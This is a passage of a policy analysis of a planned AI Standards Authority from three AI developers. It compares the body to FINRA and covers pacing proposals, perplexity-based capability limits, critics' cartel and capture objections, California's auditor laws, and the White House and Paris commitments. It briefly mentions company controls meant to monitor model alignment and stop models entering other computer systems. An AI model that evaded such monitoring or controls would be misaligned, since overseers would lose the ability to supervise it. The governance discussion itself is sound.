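The group had discussed filling posts such as chief executive and chair with Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. It had also discussed Beth Barnes, who founded the testing group METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, as possible scientific advisers. It had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano have deep technical knowledge, but Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which would be a conflict of interest if he had to judge an OpenAI model.

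### How FINRA works

FINRA's authority comes from the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and police their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which now oversees more than 3,000 firms.

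Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong. Membership was voluntary at first, but Congress let the association's members deny outside brokers the trade discounts they gave each other, which made it expensive to stay out. In 1983, Congress made membership compulsory for most of the remaining firms.

If a broker makes unauthorised trades with a customer's savings, FINRA's rules allow its examiners to demand the firm's records and question the broker. If they find a violation, FINRA can bring a disciplinary case before a hearing panel, which can fine the broker, suspend them or bar them from the industry. A bar is effective because the broker cannot move to a firm outside FINRA. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

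The SEC also supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject most of them. The SEC can inspect FINRA, change its rules, or in an extreme case withdraw its registration. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned about a private organisation having the final say over who may stay in business.

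Supervision does not guarantee good results. A committee that FINRA set up found in 2009 that its examiners had missed warnings about the investment fraud run by Allen Stanford. But FINRA's arrangements address several problems that the Authority's founders have left open:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal law | US government backing, with a legal requirement later | None |
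| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that serve the public | Voluntary testing at first, then compulsory for the US market | Undecided |
| Control of the rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC reviews them | Board with an independent majority | Board not announced |
| Checks | FINRA examines firms and can demand records | The body tests models | Accredited auditors, possibly its own tests |
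| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, bars and expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Undefined |
| Supervisor | SEC | US government | None |
| Main source of money | Fees from the industry | Industry | Not announced |

The Authority is like FINRA mainly because it would be a private body that writes rules for its own industry. The Forum already fits much of that description. FINRA is distinctive because a firm cannot leave it and stay in business, and because a regulator can overrule FINRA.

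The Authority would also have fewer funders than FINRA, where no single broker pays for much of the budget. If three AI developers shared the Authority's costs equally, each could remove a third of its budget by leaving. A law requiring all frontier developers to pay a fee would reduce that risk, as would an endowment paid in advance.

FINRA is an odd model for testing before release, because it mainly regulates the conduct of firms and brokers and does not decide whether each investment is good enough to sell. Amodei's comparison to the FAA fits this part of the plan better, since the FAA has to certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

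The early history of FINRA's predecessor suggests that a voluntary body might gain power by giving members an advantage that outsiders lack, even before a law makes it compulsory. Hassabis told Axios that having a model tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". Prestige might attract a newer developer, but probably not Meta, which is already well known. Government departments could offer a stronger incentive by buying only models that accredited auditors had checked, and insurers could charge less to cover those models. Congress allowed the brokers in FINRA's predecessor to refuse business to outsiders, but AI companies that agreed to do this without such permission would take a legal risk, since antitrust law can treat it as a boycott.

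### Amodei's essays and OpenAI's proposed limits

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, three days before OpenAI confirmed its work on a standards body. He argued that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He was worried partly because he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He proposed outside evaluators inside companies, coordination between developers, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk supported the general idea.

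In the second part, published on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his five main proposals:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block an unsafe model
- independent evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor
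- safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If a developer finished a model on 1 March, it could not use the model to work on the next one until at least 30 April. As described, the rule restricts the developer's own research but not its sales, so the company could earn money from the model during the wait. Outsiders could not easily detect a violation, which is one reason the proposal needs evaluators inside the company.

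The planned Authority might help with the testing and the evaluators, but none of the reports describes it as having the power to block a model or impose a delay. Ya Libnan quotes Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Amodei's company, one of the Authority's three founders, therefore seems to regard voluntary standards as temporary at best. According to thezvi, Amodei also presented his proposals as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of state laws.

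In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they could better understand and monitor their models. He suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a common yardstick alongside other measurements, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Altman said he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

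An advantage of perplexity is that developers can measure it during pretraining, before the model becomes a product. But a common limit would require common rules for measuring it. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives each correct token in a 100-token passage a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Another model might divide the same passage into 80 longer tokens and give the whole passage the same probability. Its perplexity would be about 13.5, although it predicts the passage equally well. Developers would have to agree on the units and the test passages, and keep those passages out of their training data.

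Pachocki's limits would be natural work for a standards authority, though nobody has reported that they are on its agenda. Adopting them would also mean an agreement between competitors to hold back, which carries a much higher antitrust risk than sharing a test.

On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. All three founding companies were thus asking for more than the Authority they had planned. Their public requests required little sacrifice from them unless governments acted, but Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model.

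### The objections

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs safeguards but objected to a few companies writing them. The reported plan gives him some grounds for the accusation, because three large competitors would help decide which models need expensive tests, and a smaller developer might have to follow standards it had no part in writing. An open drafting process and a board with an independent majority would address much of his complaint. Hassabis had proposed such a board, but it is unclear from the September reports whether the companies kept that part of his proposal.

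Meta and Nvidia had different reasons to resist. Meta had published model weights for years, and Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, so slower AI development could hurt its sales. On 14 September Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and said they were "not grounded on science". He therefore disagreed with the case for slowing down as well as with any particular regulator. By November Meta had changed its tone somewhat. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement by AI, though he did not endorse the Authority.

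David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan of 30 November "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to suit themselves. He argued that big developers could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but developers of the many small, customised models that businesses use could not. He was criticising proposed legislation, but his point about costs also applies to the Authority. A $2 million audit would take 40% of the cash of a start-up with $5 million in the bank, but would matter little to a company with billions in revenue.

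Exempting small developers reduces this problem, and both Hassabis's proposal and the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill include such an exemption. But a threshold based on company size could miss smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, a worry of safety advocates quoted in the same Axios article. A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to measure but would better match the danger the model poses.

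Other critics thought the companies were offering too little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Karpf concluded that someone else should set the pace, even if Amodei was sincere. Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

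A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that a new organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations just to respond to public concern. The history of the Partnership and the Forum offers some support for this objection.

*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers a more specific alternative. A federal regulator would set minimum standards, drawing on industry practice and independent research, and could not later lower them. It could also intervene in an emergency, subject to quick court review. The arrangement would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejected a full pause or ban as infeasible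 and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

### California's competing system of auditors

California was building something similar to part of the Authority, with the force of law. In 2026 the governor signed two laws that set up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November the state published recommendations from a group of experts (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The group included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers.

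They advised that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They also wanted California to be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement. Most of these recommendations would take effect only if the legislature passed them into law.

California and the Authority could accredit auditors separately. A developer might then have to satisfy both, or the state might recognize the Authority's accreditation if it met the state's requirements. Recognition by the state would give the Authority some of the government backing it lost in Washington, at least for companies that do business in California.

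### The White House accord and the Paris call

On 29 September, five days after the report about the Authority, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes the accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company should monitor its models with internal controls, make a team responsible for those controls, have an outside party assess them, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the results.

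The accord also commits the companies to meeting regularly to set standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, thought this commitment might matter most if it worked like the antitrust waiver Amodei had sought. That seems optimistic, since a voluntary accord does not change antitrust law or stop a private lawsuit. The meetings, which would include Meta and Nvidia, could still produce standards that the Authority would otherwise write.

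On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on a timetable, CNA reported. By 31 December the companies should have formed their internal teams, hired an external auditor, and announced how their controls will monitor a model's alignment and keep it from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim to" have the independent board committee meet by then.

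The dates improve on the earlier commitments because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, but they don't show whether that auditor is competent. Each company seems free to choose its own auditor and set its own internal standards, and failures are reported to the company's own committee. Accredited auditors and common standards from the Authority could solve much of this problem.

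In November a different group signed the Paris call for AI safety and security: ten AI companies and the governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit. The companies promised some independent testing, early warnings, common technical standards, and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. Neither the United States nor China signed, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

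| | Standards Authority (planned) | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Those three, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral, but not Google or Meta |
| Outside checks | Testing before release, accredited auditors | Assessment of each company's controls | Some independent testing of models |
| Warnings | Rules for reporting incidents | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Early warnings and reporting |
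| Power to stop a model | None reported | None | Companies promise to shut down failing systems |
| Penalty | Undefined | None | Unclear |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies involved in all three. Cohere signed the Paris call, which fits Gomez's argument that he objected to exclusion and not to safety rules themselves. Google did not sign, which is harder to explain because Hassabis had started the discussion of a standards body.

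### Which earlier weaknesses the plan would remove

The plan could help most with vague promises, a weakness in the guidance of both the Partnership and the Forum. The Authority's job would be to make earlier pledges more specific. This would help only if the three founders accept figures that some of them would currently fail to meet.

The authority would also make breaches easier to detect. Neither existing body inspects its members, so accredited auditors with good access would be a large change. How much this alters a company's behaviour depends on what happens after a bad report. In the two-developer example, a developer gains 2 by releasing while its rival delays. Suppose auditors raise the chance of catching this from 20 to 80 per cent. If the only result is embarrassment, counted as a loss of 1, the expected penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the developer still does better by releasing.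 If large customers leave and the loss is 4, the expected penalty rises from 0.8 to 3.2. That is more than the gain of 2, so a developer that expects its rival to delay does better by delaying too.

Faster detection can help even without a formal penalty, as the repeated version of that example showed. But an auditor can only detect a breach of commitments a company has made, and no report suggests that the Authority will set a minimum testing period or coordinate delays.

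Incident rules might also prompt the early private warnings that the Forum's members apparently did not exchange in July 2026. A rule with a deadline would give a company less discretion over what to share, and an auditor could compare the company's internal records with the notices it sent.

A private standard still could not bind a developer that refuses to join, whether that is Meta, a Chinese company or a start-up that publishes its weights. The plan may worsen this problem for a time if members accept longer testing and outsiders do not. The authority's independence is also uncertain, because the founders could still adopt the board that Hassabis described, with most seats held by people from outside the industry.

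The easiest way to give the Authority some force would be to let it publish a member's failed audit without that member's permission. This would require only a clause in the contract that each company signs when it joins, not a new law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to that clause before the launch. If they refused, it would suggest that they did not intend the audits to influence a release that one of them badly wanted to make.
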